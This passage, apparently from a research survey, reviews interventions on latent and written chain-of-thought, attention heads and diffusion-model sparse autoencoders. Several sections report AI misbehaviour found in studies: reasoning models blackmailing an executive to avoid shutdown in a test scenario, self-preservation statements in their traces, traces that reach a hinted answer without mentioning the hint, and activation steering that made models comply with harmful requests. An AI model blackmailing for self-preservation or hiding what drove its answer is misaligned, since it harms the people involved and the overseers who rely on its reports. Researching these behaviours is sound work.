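*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* tests whether the answer depends on the latent steps by intervening on Coconut and CODI models built from GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen. The *flip rate* of a step is the share of questions whose answer changes when the researchers zero that step and let the later steps recompute.

Several models reach flip rates of 10–20% or more on GSM8K, while most rates stay below 10% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The rate depends on which step is missing, and in several cases it peaks at a middle step. Coconut generally has a higher flip rate than CODI on the same base model. Stronger base models have lower flip rates, but their rates still vary by step.

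Neither model produces a vector of zeros in normal use, so some flips could occur because the input is unusual. The researchers checked this with five other replacements: the average latent state, the average for that step, and noise added to either average or to the original state. The relative importance of the steps stayed similar, although weaker replacements caused fewer flips, and both examples they show come from CODI on Llama. An average of many latent states may also be unlike any state the model produces, so this check makes the profile more believable but doesn't rule out that unusual inputs caused some of the flips.

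### Decodable at step 2, necessary at step 4

The same study also cuts the latent reasoning short after step $k$ and makes the model answer at once. If $k_i$ is the first cut at which question $i$ gets the correct answer, the solved fraction is

$$S(k) = \text{share of questions with } k_i \le k$$

On CommonsenseQA, the curve rises within the first few steps and then levels off. On GSM8K, it often keeps rising up to step 6.

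This measure can exceed the model's actual accuracy, because a question stays solved even if later cuts produce a wrong answer. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a model that guessed at random and independently at every cut would reach $S(6) = 1 - 0.8^6 \approx 74\%$. The inflation should be smaller in practice, because real answers at successive cuts are far from independent. Lucky guesses are much rarer on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number.

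A correct answer may be decodable at step 2 even if the model loses it when step 4 is zeroed. Suppose a model runs for six steps, works out the answer at step 2, copies it forward at each later step, and answers from the last step available. Stopping after step 2 gives the right answer, but zeroing step 4 in a full run loses it because steps 5 and 6 have nothing to copy.

The two results may also come from different questions. If 40% of answers are decodable at step 2 and 15% flip without step 4, the two groups need not overlap. Flips also include answers that were already wrong, which are excluded from $S(k)$.

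A third possibility is that later steps settle a choice that is still open. The researchers took yes/no questions that a model answered differently across repeated runs, and measured the support for the less likely answer at each step. When they scored the two answers in the model's usual answer format, one dominated from the start. Using a separate probe on the latent states, they found considerable support for both answers until the final step, when it dropped. One answer can therefore score higher from early on while the latent state still holds information about the other.

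### Which steps influence which

To trace influence between steps, the researchers zero step $t$, stop at a later step $s$, and compare the model's predictions for the correct answer's tokens with those from an intact run stopped at the same place:

$$W_{t,s} = \text{average over questions of } \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p^{(s)}_{\text{intact}} \,\|\, p^{(s)}_{\text{without } t}\bigr)$$

The KL divergence is zero if the two sets of predictions agree and grows as they differ more. *Locality* is the share of the total in $W$ that lies between neighbouring steps. Six steps form 15 pairs, of which 5 are neighbours, so locality would be 1/3 if influence were spread evenly over all pairs. It would be 1 for a strict chain.

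On GSM8K, models that write out their reasoning have a locality of at least 0.6 with every base model, so their steps nearly form a chain. Latent models have markedly lower locality, and their strongest connections often skip several steps. In Coconut, early steps often connect most strongly to the last one, while CODI's pattern varies more with the base model.

```
written: 1 -> 2 -> 3 -> 4 -> 5 -> 6
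latent:  1 --------------------> 6
              2 ---------------> 6     (typical of Coconut)
```

These are total effects, however, so a large $W_{1,6}$ doesn't prove that step 1 influences step 6 directly. Step 1 would also appear to affect only step 6 if each step influenced only the next and the early readouts barely responded to anything. A direct route does exist, because latent steps stay in the sequence, but showing that the model uses it would require freezing steps 2 to 5 at their original values, which the study did not do.

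The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven. A written step spans several tokens, but the researchers represent it by the hidden state at its last token. Altering that state leaves the step's other tokens available to later steps, whereas zeroing a latent step removes everything at that position.

### What removing one step can miss

If the six latent steps are redundant with one another, all six flip rates could be low even in a model that fails when every step is removed. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) removed all the latent steps at once from GPT-2 models trained on ProsQA or GSM8K. They also trained a control, *pause-as-thought*, which goes through Coconut's training stages but receives fixed learned tokens in place of its own hidden states. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

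| Model | ProsQA, intact | ProsQA, steps removed | GSM8K, intact | GSM8K, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

On arithmetic, Coconut loses at least 78% of its correct answers. On ProsQA, the first three models lose a negligible share of theirs, which casts doubt on the claim that Coconut's latent steps carry out a search on that task.

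The last row is a version of Coconut that revisited other training stages throughout training, and its arithmetic *improves* without latent steps. One likely reason is that the earliest stage teaches the model to write out its solution when it has no latent steps. Without them, the model may have returned to written reasoning, which scored 41.9% in the same study. If so, even removing every latent step does not cleanly measure their contribution.

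Aswal and colleagues also copied activations from a run on one question into a run on a question with a different answer, and measured how much this restored the first run's output. On arithmetic, copying a single latent position restored little, while copying all of them together restored more than any other set of positions in Coconut and CODI. If the latent steps were fully redundant, restoring any one of them would have been enough. But the other latent positions still held content from the second question, which may have overridden the restored step.

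### The case that latent steps are placeholders

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that Coconut's latent steps are mostly placeholders. They trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ProntoQA, another set of logic puzzles, using either five latent steps or written reasoning. They then gave each model reasoning it had produced for a different question and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many school and university subjects.

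| Model | Written: accuracy | Written: answers changed | Latent: accuracy | Latent: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 52.8% | 60.9 → 61.0 | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3 | 73.1% | 39.7 → 40.6 | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 62.3% | 71.3 → 69.9 | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.9% | 74.4 → 71.0 | 23.1% |

Swapping latent steps changes some answers but hardly affects accuracy, so about as many answers must become correct as become wrong. Swapping written reasoning greatly reduces accuracy, perhaps partly because the text states a conclusion that the model could copy.

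Zhang and colleagues also changed hidden states during reasoning to try to make the models comply with harmful requests. Changing them at the written tokens worked in 50% and 58% of cases for the two Llama models, against 5% and 0% at the latent steps. For Qwen, the rates were nearly equal (12% and 10%), and Falcon resisted even when they altered every token. When they tried to steer the models towards a cheerful persona, changes at the written tokens worked better in all four models.

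They also argue that Coconut relies on shortcuts. They trained Llama 3 with Coconut on exam questions where option C was correct about 75% of the time. On a balanced test, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% after training on ordinary data. In a second experiment, the training questions required combining several facts and came with added passages that hinted at the right answer. The model scored nearly 100% with such hints, 13% without any, and almost zero when the hints pointed to a wrong answer.

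These results show that Coconut training doesn't protect a model from shortcuts, but not that latent steps cause the problem. To test that, Zhang and colleagues would have needed to train a comparison model on the same biased data with written reasoning or no reasoning. They point out that errors following misleading hints rose from 20% after the first epoch (one pass through the training data), which used only written reasoning, to nearly 100% after the second, when latent steps began. But by then the model had also seen the hints twice as many times.

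### Readable steps in arithmetic

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, also found that latent steps contribute little in logic puzzles. Their Coconut and CODI models almost always gave the same answer on ProntoQA and ProsQA with no latent steps, whereas models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47–98% of their steps. They therefore looked for readable reasoning only in arithmetic.

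Their search decoded ten tokens from each latent step and checked whether these contained a complete correct solution, with every operand appearing before the result it produced. When operands could also come from the question, they found such a solution for 65–93% of correct answers and 24–36% of wrong ones. Solutions from other questions matched only 2–8% of the time, even when the search could take the best of five, so the decoded tokens do not match arbitrary calculations.

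A second method needs no reference solution. It proposes a calculation for each latent step, changes one number in the question, and checks whether the decoded result changes accordingly. For Coconut on GPT-2, it found a full solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three such checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. On Llama, the rate was up to 49 percentage points lower.

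The test changes the question but does not directly alter the latent steps. A latent step could therefore track the calculation faithfully while the answer comes from elsewhere, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe say that their evidence is correlational. Aswal and colleagues found that decoded tokens matched intermediate results more often in their pause-as-thought control than in CODI, although the control never feeds a hidden state back. The control also reproduced the supposed signs of breadth-first search on ProsQA. Readable intermediate results therefore do not depend on the feedback that defines latent reasoning.

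### Models, tasks or measures?

Some of the disagreement is about how to describe similar numbers. Zhang and colleagues found that swapping latent steps changed 8–23% of answers, and compared this with the much larger effect of swapping written reasoning. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* found that answers changed at rates in the same range, but concluded that latent steps are functional, since the natural comparison there is with no effect.

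In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe early latent steps as causal hubs, but their figures could also support the view that latent steps have little effect on answers. Removing every latent step flipped 10.7% of answers. Replacing the steps with those from another problem flipped only 2.5%, compared with 95.0% for written reasoning, so the presence of latent steps seems to matter more here than their content. Small edits designed to favour a chosen answer flipped up to 24.1%, which shows that the steps can influence the output but doesn't show that they normally do.

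The difference in tasks explains more of the conflict. Zhang and colleagues intervened on exam questions, harmful requests and questions of opinion, but not on arithmetic, where the other studies find the largest effects. Their models had also learned to use latent steps from logic puzzles, and could probably answer many exam questions without reasoning. Model size could contribute too, since larger models had lower flip rates in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*.

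How much a model relies on its latent steps also depends on how it was trained. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested CoLaR, which trains each latent step to match a compressed stretch of written reasoning. Without latent steps, CoLaR's accuracy fell to nearly zero on GSM8K and to about chance on ProsQA. CODI on Llama still solved around 30% of GSM8K without them, close to the 30.9% that Shen and colleagues report for a Llama model trained to answer immediately. CODI may therefore just be answering directly when its latent steps are removed.

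Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this more directly by training each model to answer either immediately, with latent steps, or with written reasoning. On the logic puzzles, the accuracy of immediate and latent answers differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. On GSM8K, latent answers were 5.9 points more accurate for CODI on GPT-2, but immediate answers were 2.4 points more accurate for CODI on Llama. For Coconut, the difference was under one point. Learning all three modes together may have weakened the latent one. Even so, the large losses on arithmetic after removing latent steps occur partly because those models never learned to answer without them.

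## Which sentences of a written chain of thought matter

When researchers zero a latent step, they give the model an input it would never produce itself. With written reasoning, they can instead replace a sentence with one the model writes. A language model picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so researchers can stop it before a sentence, then let it write a new one and continue to a final answer. They call each continuation a *rollout*. Many rollouts from the same point give a distribution of final answers, and a sentence is important if it changes that distribution.

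### Three measures of importance

Suppose a trace, meaning one complete chain of thought, has sentences $S_1, \dots, S_n$. Each measure compares two answer distributions, $p$ and $q$, by their KL divergence:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

*Forced-answer importance* comes from interrupting the model and demanding an answer. If $F_i$ is the distribution of answers when the model has to stop after sentence $i$, then

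$$\text{forced}(i) = D(F_{i-1} \,\|\, F_i)$$

In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues introduced *counterfactual importance*, which lets the model finish its reasoning. They go back to just before sentence $i$ and let the model write a replacement $T_i$ and everything after it. Many replacements only reword the original, so they keep the rollouts in which $T_i$ differs in meaning from $S_i$, written $T_i \not\approx S_i$. If $A$ is the final answer,

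$$\text{counterfactual}(i) = D\bigl(p(A \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \,\|\, p(A \mid S_i)\bigr)$$

An embedding model, which gives similar sentences similar vectors, decides what counts as different.

In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues added a stricter measure, *counterfactual++ importance*, which keeps the idea out of the whole remaining trace:

$$\text{counterfactual++}(i) = D\bigl(p(A \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i) \,\|\, p(A \mid S_i)\bigr)$$

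Here is an example with invented numbers. A shop takes 20% off a coat, then another 10% off the reduced price. The total discount is 28%, but a careless solver would say 30%. Sentence 3 of the model's chain of thought is "The second discount applies to the reduced price." The model writes 100 replacements for this sentence, and 40 of them differ from the original in meaning.

| Condition | Answers of 28% | Other answers (all 30%) |
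|---|---|---|
| Forced to answer before sentence 3 | 30 | 70 |
| Forced to answer after sentence 3 | 40 | 60 |
| Continues after sentence 3 | 90 | 10 |
| Continues after a replacement with a different meaning | 29 | 11 |
| Continues with the idea kept out of the whole remaining trace | 8 | 32 |

The forced-answer importance is only 0.02, because the model has not yet multiplied 0.8 by 0.9 when it has to answer. The counterfactual importance is 0.12, which is still low because the model makes the same point in a later sentence in 30 of the 40 rollouts. Of those 30, 27 end in the right answer, compared with only 2 of the 10 in which the model never makes the point again. Keeping the idea out of all 40 rollouts gives a counterfactual++ importance of 1.36.

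A sentence can therefore look unimportant because the model writes it again, much as Ouro's later loops restore a deleted concept.

### Plans and backtracking score highest

Bogdan and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason like the larger DeepSeek-R1. From MATH, a set of competition questions, they chose ten hard problems that the model solves 25–75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace, averaging 144 sentences. They ran 100 rollouts from each sentence and left out sentences written after more than 98% of rollouts had converged on one answer.

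Calculations looked most important when measured with forced answers. But plans, such as "I'll solve this by applying the area formula", and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking ("Wait, I made a mistake earlier"), scored higher on counterfactual importance. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern.

The two results are compatible because once the model has a plan, it usually carries out much the same calculation however often researchers resample it. The plan has already determined the answer by the time the calculation makes it available. The scores for calculations are also less reliable, because few of the replacements differ in meaning from the original. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become noisy when there are only a handful of such replacements.

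One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first heads towards 20, but the answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits. Accuracy over rollouts falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model starts converting the number to decimal. Forcing the model to answer at sentence 13 doesn't reveal this rise, because the conversion takes another twenty sentences.

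### When the model no longer needs more text

Forced answers are better for finding out how much of a trace the model needs. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) forced three models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning on mathematics, logic and science problems. It kept only traces in which the reasoning clearly affected the answer. The model's confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, called the *commitment boundary*. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came 43–68% of the way through that model's traces, but often after only 13–23% in Gemma 4.

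Scalena and colleagues conclude that the sentences after the boundary have little or no influence on the answer. They tested this by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered numbers after it.

However, when they altered the early numbers, they also cut off the rest of the trace, so later sentences could not correct the errors. When they altered the late numbers, the early reasoning stayed intact. Altering half of the late numbers still changed 28% of the answers, so that text has some effect on the answer.

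### How one sentence leads to another

Rollouts can also show how a sentence affects later sentences. Bogdan and colleagues measure how much keeping sentence $i$ raises the chance that something similar to a later sentence $S_k$ appears:

$$\text{importance}(S_i \to S_k) = P(S_k \text{ appears} \mid S_i) - P(S_k \text{ appears} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)$$

In a problem about counting digits in page numbers, the remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the chance of each of five later checks by 0.25 to 0.32. An earlier sentence that added up all the 4s lowered the chance of one of those checks by 0.22.

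These are total effects. To look for direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues leave the text unchanged, prevent all later tokens from attending to sentence $i$, and measure how much the predictions for each later sentence change. The two measures correlate at only 0.20 on average, and at 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The correlation is low partly because of noise and partly because total and direct effects can differ.

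Masking isolates a sentence's direct effect only in the sense that the text in between stays fixed. The activations in between can still change. Suppose sentence 2 affects the activations at sentence 5, and sentence 8 attends to sentence 5. Masking sentence 2 then changes the predictions at sentence 8, even if sentence 8 never attended to sentence 2. As with the influence graphs for latent steps, isolating the direct effect would also require freezing the activations in between.

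Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use AttriCoT, which takes less compute. They delete one sentence at a time and measure how much less likely the remaining sentences become. A single pass through the model gives a deletion's effect on every later sentence. They then fit a linear model to these changes. On GSM8K, AttriCoT's scores did up to 15–30% better than masking on a test of how well they reflect the model's behaviour.

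AttriCoT explains one trace and does not measure what the model would have written instead. By default, it removes only one sentence at a time, so it can miss redundancy. A variant that also removes pairs of sentences could detect that two sentences are redundant, but the linear model has no term for their joint effect, so it would spread that effect over their separate scores.

### What happens when a removed idea returns

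Macar and colleagues studied a test scenario in which an AI agent reads company emails and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and ran 100 rollouts per sentence.

They call an idea's persistence its *resilience*. After replacing a sentence, they search the new continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the similarity is above a threshold, they resample from that point and search again. Resilience is the number of rounds the idea survives, up to a fixed maximum.

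Macar and colleagues found that statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models, at about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance, which is measured with removed ideas prevented from returning, was close to zero, at about 0.001 to 0.003. Ordinary counterfactual importance was roughly the same for every type of sentence, but plans clearly scored higher than the rest on counterfactual++ importance.

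Macar and colleagues suggest that the models write statements about self-preservation to justify a decision that comes from finding leverage and making a plan. Sampling noise tends to raise a KL divergence, so a score near zero is fairly good evidence that these sentences had little effect. But the scenario is a single prompt, and they caution that a goal could influence a model internally without depending on the sentences that express it.

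Resampling each time an idea returns is also better than discarding the rollouts in which it returns. In the coat example, the 10 rollouts that never return to the second discount may come from unusually careless reasoning. Keeping only those would bias the comparison, just as matching patients on a CD4 count that the treatment had changed would. Resampling at each return avoids most of this bias because it keeps the text written up to that point. It can't help when the idea comes back every time, because no rollout without the idea is left to measure.

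Single-sentence scores can also be low because many sentences each shift the answer slightly in the same direction. Macar and colleagues gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each question, they picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first $i$ sentences into a prompt without the hint and ran 100 rollouts.

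The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as researchers copied more sentences, rather than jumping at a single sentence. The hint seems to bias many small choices, including whether to backtrack. Hinted traces contained the word "Wait" 30% less often. The text of such a trace can determine the answer as a whole even if no single sentence is very important.

### Handwritten and resampled sentences

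Many earlier studies edited reasoning by hand. If such an edit has no effect, the idea it expresses may be unimportant, or the model may have rejected a sentence it would not have written. Reasoning models are good at recovering from text they did not write. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), Phi-4-reasoning-plus still solved 96–98% of a set of logic problems with one to five wrong continuations inserted into its reasoning.

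To avoid this problem, Macar and colleagues have the model write many candidates for the next sentence, then they choose one that expresses the meaning they want, such as doubt or an ethical concern. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, these resampled sentences changed the final decision far more than handwritten ones did. Some removed the harmful behaviour completely. Sentences copied from other models, or from the same model in another context, like the handwritten ones, had small effects.

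Macar and colleagues also checked whether the text immediately after the insertion ignored it, acknowledged it, or changed plan:

| Task | Handwritten: ignored | Handwritten: plan changed | Resampled: ignored | Resampled: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 24.5% | 64.7% | 11.4% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 78.5% | 7.1% | 87.4% |
| Mathematics | 9.2% | 64.7% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

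The mathematics results show the opposite, perhaps because a correction to a calculation depends less on context. Handwritten edits therefore do not always understate an effect. The resampled sentences are also more specific to their context. "However, that's speculative" casts doubt on a particular plan, while a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything. Some of the difference may come from what the sentences say rather than who wrote them.

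### Sufficiency and necessity

In *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapt definitions from Pearl's work on causation. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that inserting a whole chain of reasoning would turn a wrong answer into a right one. In practice, they set it to 1 if the chain gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. The *probability of necessity* of a single step is the chance that a right answer would become wrong if the model continued from a corrupted version of that step.

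For a chain $S$ that always gives the right answer $y$, they combine the two into one score for step $t$. If $S'$ is the chain with step $t$ replaced and everything after it rewritten,

$$\text{PNS}(t) = P(A_S = y,\ A_{S'} \ne y) \approx 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} V_j$$

Here $k$ is the number of rollouts, and $V_j$ is a second model's judgement of whether rollout $j$ is sound. If 9 of 10 rollouts are sound without the step, its score is 0.1. The algorithm drops steps whose score falls below a chosen threshold.

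Suppose the model works out at step 2, and again at step 5, that there are 14 apples, and it needs this total to answer. If we replace step 2, the model can still work out the total later, and if we replace step 5, it already has the total from step 2. Both steps therefore score 0, even though the model could not answer without the total. The sufficiency score doesn't help, because it is 1 and measures the whole chain rather than either step. The added-last effect would reveal the problem, since restoring either step to a chain that lacks both would recover the answer.

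A rule from Yu and colleagues can prevent this mistake by requiring the replacement and everything after it to differ in meaning from the original step and the steps that followed it. When the algorithm tests step 2, the model can't work out the total again, so the rollouts fail and the step scores 1. When it tests step 5, the total is still available from step 2, so step 5 scores 0 and the algorithm correctly keeps one copy.

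This depends on how strictly they enforce the rule. Taken literally, it would keep the rollout from reaching the original final answer, so every step would look necessary. If they enforce it loosely, the model can repeat the total and both steps look unnecessary again. Only one of their three ways of generating replacements prompts the model to avoid the meaning of the step it replaces.

In one setting, pruning cut GSM8K reasoning traces from 23.9 steps to 3.0 while accuracy rose from 93.3% to 97.9%. But the algorithm uses the correct answer to decide which steps to keep, so the gain is not evidence that shorter reasoning works better on new problems.

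Yu and colleagues tested that separately by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on pruned traces. On 500 MATH problems, its average number of steps fell from 77.2 to 33.1 and its accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.2%. Training on the unpruned traces gave longer solutions (54.7 steps) but higher accuracy (81.6%). In the other two models they trained, the pruned traces gave higher accuracy than the unpruned ones on the same problems.

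### Thresholds, cost and traces of different length

Every measure that removes an idea depends on a rule for recognising that idea. *Thought Anchors* counts a replacement as different if its similarity to the original is below 0.8. That threshold is the median similarity between originals and replacements, so half of all replacements count as different. If a laxer rule counted all 100 replacements in the coat example as different, the counterfactual importance would fall from 0.12 to 0.02. The embeddings of "The answer is 19" and "The answer is 20" may also be nearly the same, although the difference between the sentences is crucial.

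Resampling also takes a lot of compute. A 144-sentence trace with 100 rollouts per sentence needs 14,400 rollouts, or about 30 million tokens if a typical rollout is half as long as the average trace.

Macar and colleagues used less computation per trace in a study of how a model screens résumés by resampling only once from each sentence. They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, grouped sentences with similar meanings, and averaged each group's effect on the decision to offer an interview. For all eight résumés, some version of "the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of an interview, by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in rejection 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already settled the decision.

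Grouping sentences by meaning also lets researchers compare traces of different lengths, where sentence 40 of one trace has no natural counterpart in another. But the same words can have different effects in different contexts. Macar and colleagues say that remarks about a candidate being overqualified discourage an interview, yet in their tables "So maybe he's overqualified" slightly raised the chance of an interview for four of the eight résumés.

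Bogdan and colleagues plot sentences by their relative position, so the 50th sentence of 100 lines up with the 150th of 300, even though the two may belong to different stages of the reasoning. Scalena and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b's traces were more than twice as long when the model became confident in a different answer along the way. Aligning traces at the commitment boundary would be better for studying how answers form, for the same reason that it helps to align Huginn's tokens by convergence. Sentence length also matters, so Wei and colleagues average their scores over the tokens in each sentence.

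### What the text causes and what the activations compute

Replacing a sentence changes both the words and the activations at its token positions. If the answer then changes, the words may have carried necessary information, or the model may have used those positions for some other computation. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) raises the possibility that the meaning of reasoning steps sometimes matters less than the extra computing time they provide.

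*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) changes the activations without changing the words. It copies hidden states from a run without reasoning into the positions of the reasoning tokens, then measures how much less likely the answer becomes. As a control, it does the same at an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning. The control matters because the method counts any increase in the answer's likelihood as zero, so noise alone can produce a positive score.

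### Does a head's role change during a trace?

Some heads seem to repeat the same operation at each written step. *Opening the Black Box* describes *iteration heads*, which carry intermediate results forward. In a counting task, such a head attends to "Step 4" when the model writes "Step 5". *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) selects the most important heads separately for each role in a deduction. It removes these heads at every token to test them, so the test can't show whether they do different things at different sentences.

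Bogdan and colleagues looked for *receiver heads*, which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. These heads mostly attend to plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks. Removing the 512 strongest receiver heads, out of the model's 1,920 heads, reduced accuracy from 64.1% to 27.7%, while removing 512 other heads from the same layers reduced it to 37.3%. Removing 128 heads made no clear difference in either case. They removed heads for the whole trace and scored each head by its average behaviour over whole traces, so a head that acted as a receiver only in the first half would get a lower score.

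In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) come closer to studying individual steps, using a 500-million-parameter Qwen model and 32 maths word problems. For each reasoning token, they copied one attention head's output into a run without reasoning, at the point where the model gives its answer. Copying a single head's output had little effect, but copying a selected set together moved the answer towards the one the model gives after reasoning.

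They then averaged the results by part of speech, which combines nouns at the start of a trace with nouns at the end. They also assigned each head only to the part of speech where it worked best, so a head with two roles would appear to have one.

Removing one selected set of heads at every step reduced the number of correct answers from 21 to 0, while removing random heads reduced it to 12. But removing heads chosen by the same procedure using random activations reduced it to 4, so much of the damage may come from removing heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. Dura and colleagues say they cannot isolate the roles of individual heads.

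*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) limits its test of reasoning to the stage in which models retrieve the next item to count. Removing enough of the heads selected for this stage impaired retrieval more than removing random heads from the same layers. The paper also tests different heads in models that answer without reasoning, but warns against comparing the two results because the outcomes, inputs and intervention lengths differ.

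None of these experiments includes the most direct test of whether a head's role changes, which would be to remove the same head at a planning sentence in one run and at a calculation in another, then compare the rollouts. Both runs would need to measure the same outcome and remove the head for the same number of tokens.

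## Learning features that span denoising steps

Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a diffusion model have to decide what counts as the same feature at different denoising steps. If $x$ is the activation and the *code* $h$ lists the strength of each feature, the SAE computes

$$h = S(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $S$ sets all but the largest entries to zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Training mostly minimises the error in $\hat{x}$, so the features depend heavily on what researchers choose as $x$.

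### Separate, shared and step-conditioned dictionaries

Tinaz and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the first, middle and last steps of Stable Diffusion v1.4, so each SAE can adapt to the activations at its step. However, nothing links the features of one SAE to those of another. To follow a cartoon style across steps, they picked a feature for it at the middle step, then looked at the other steps for the feature with the most similar word label. But features with similar labels can still affect the image differently.

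Training a dictionary at one step and reusing it at the others takes less work. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues did this in *One-Step is Enough* (2024) with SDXL Turbo, which can produce an image in a single step. Without further training, the dictionary also reconstructed activations well in the model's four-step mode and in a 20-step run of the related model SDXL. The codes at neighbouring steps were very similar.

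Small changes between neighbouring steps can add up, though. Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary on all 50 steps of SDXL and listed the top five features for each concept at each step. In one block of the network, the average overlap with the first step's list fell from 0.746 to 0.485 over the course of denoising. A dictionary trained at a single step may therefore lack features that matter at later steps. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, trained mostly on single-step images from FLUX.1 and left intermediate steps to future work.

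In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) also trained one SAE on activations from all 50 steps, without giving it the step number. Each feature therefore has the same direction at every step, and only its strength can change. To find the features for a concept, they scored each feature separately at each step. The score is the feature's share of all activation in images with the concept minus its share in images without it. If the model represents a concept in one direction at early steps and another at later steps, the SAE needs two features for it, and nothing in the SAE shows that they represent the same concept.

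A shared dictionary can also receive the step as an input. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, adjust each activation before encoding it:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x \cdot (1 + \text{scale}_t) + \text{shift}_t$$

Suppose one number in the activation averages 6 at an early step and 2 at a late one. A scale of $-2/3$ at the early step multiplies the number by $1 - 2/3 = 1/3$, which brings its average down to 2, so the same encoder weights can work at both steps. The scales and shifts start from values that the diffusion model uses to adjust its layers to the step. The decoder's directions stay the same at every step.

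The adjustment improved reconstruction only slightly. On new images, it reduced TIDE's squared error from 0.0123 to 0.0102 and raised the cosine similarity between original and reconstruction from 0.935 to 0.944. Training on a random sixteenth of the image positions, with no information about the step, raised the similarity further, to 0.962. The training loss penalises differences between neighbouring steps, so if TIDE's features appear to change smoothly, that may partly reflect the loss.

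Conditioning on the step matters more in some cases than others. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) uses the same adjustment in networks that predict an MLP's output from its input. Without it, the networks for FLUX.1's text tokens had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. Lei and Yao add a step-dependent bias to the code. Removing it barely changed how consistently they found a concept's features in different parts of the run (the overlap fell from 0.735 to 0.720).

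### One dictionary for the whole run

All of these SAEs encode each step separately. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) encode the whole run at once. They recorded a middle layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the internal image has 8 × 8 positions with 1,280 numbers each. They kept six steps from a 50-step run, about ten apart. The six activations at one position form a *trajectory*, which the SAE takes as a single input of 7,680 numbers.

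Each feature in this dictionary has six directions, one for each step, but only one strength for the whole run. The feature's direction can therefore change from step to step, but its timing is fixed because the same strength multiplies all six directions. If a tiger appears at the second step in one image and at the fourth in another, the dictionary needs a different feature for each case. The strengths also can't be computed until the run has finished, because the encoder needs all six activations.

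| Dictionary | Can one feature cover all steps? | Can its direction change? | Can its timing vary between images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per step | No | No | No |
| Shared by all steps | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conditioned on the step | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trained on trajectories | Yes | Yes | No |

Training directly on trajectories has another drawback, which the earlier example of a state that halves at every step illustrates. Suppose a component adds 4 at step 2 of 5 and nothing at the other steps. The states are then

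$$(0,\ 4,\ 2,\ 1,\ 0.5)$$

Only one thing happened, at step 2, but a feature that reconstructs these states has to be nonzero at four steps. Its values over time mix that event with what the later steps carried over.

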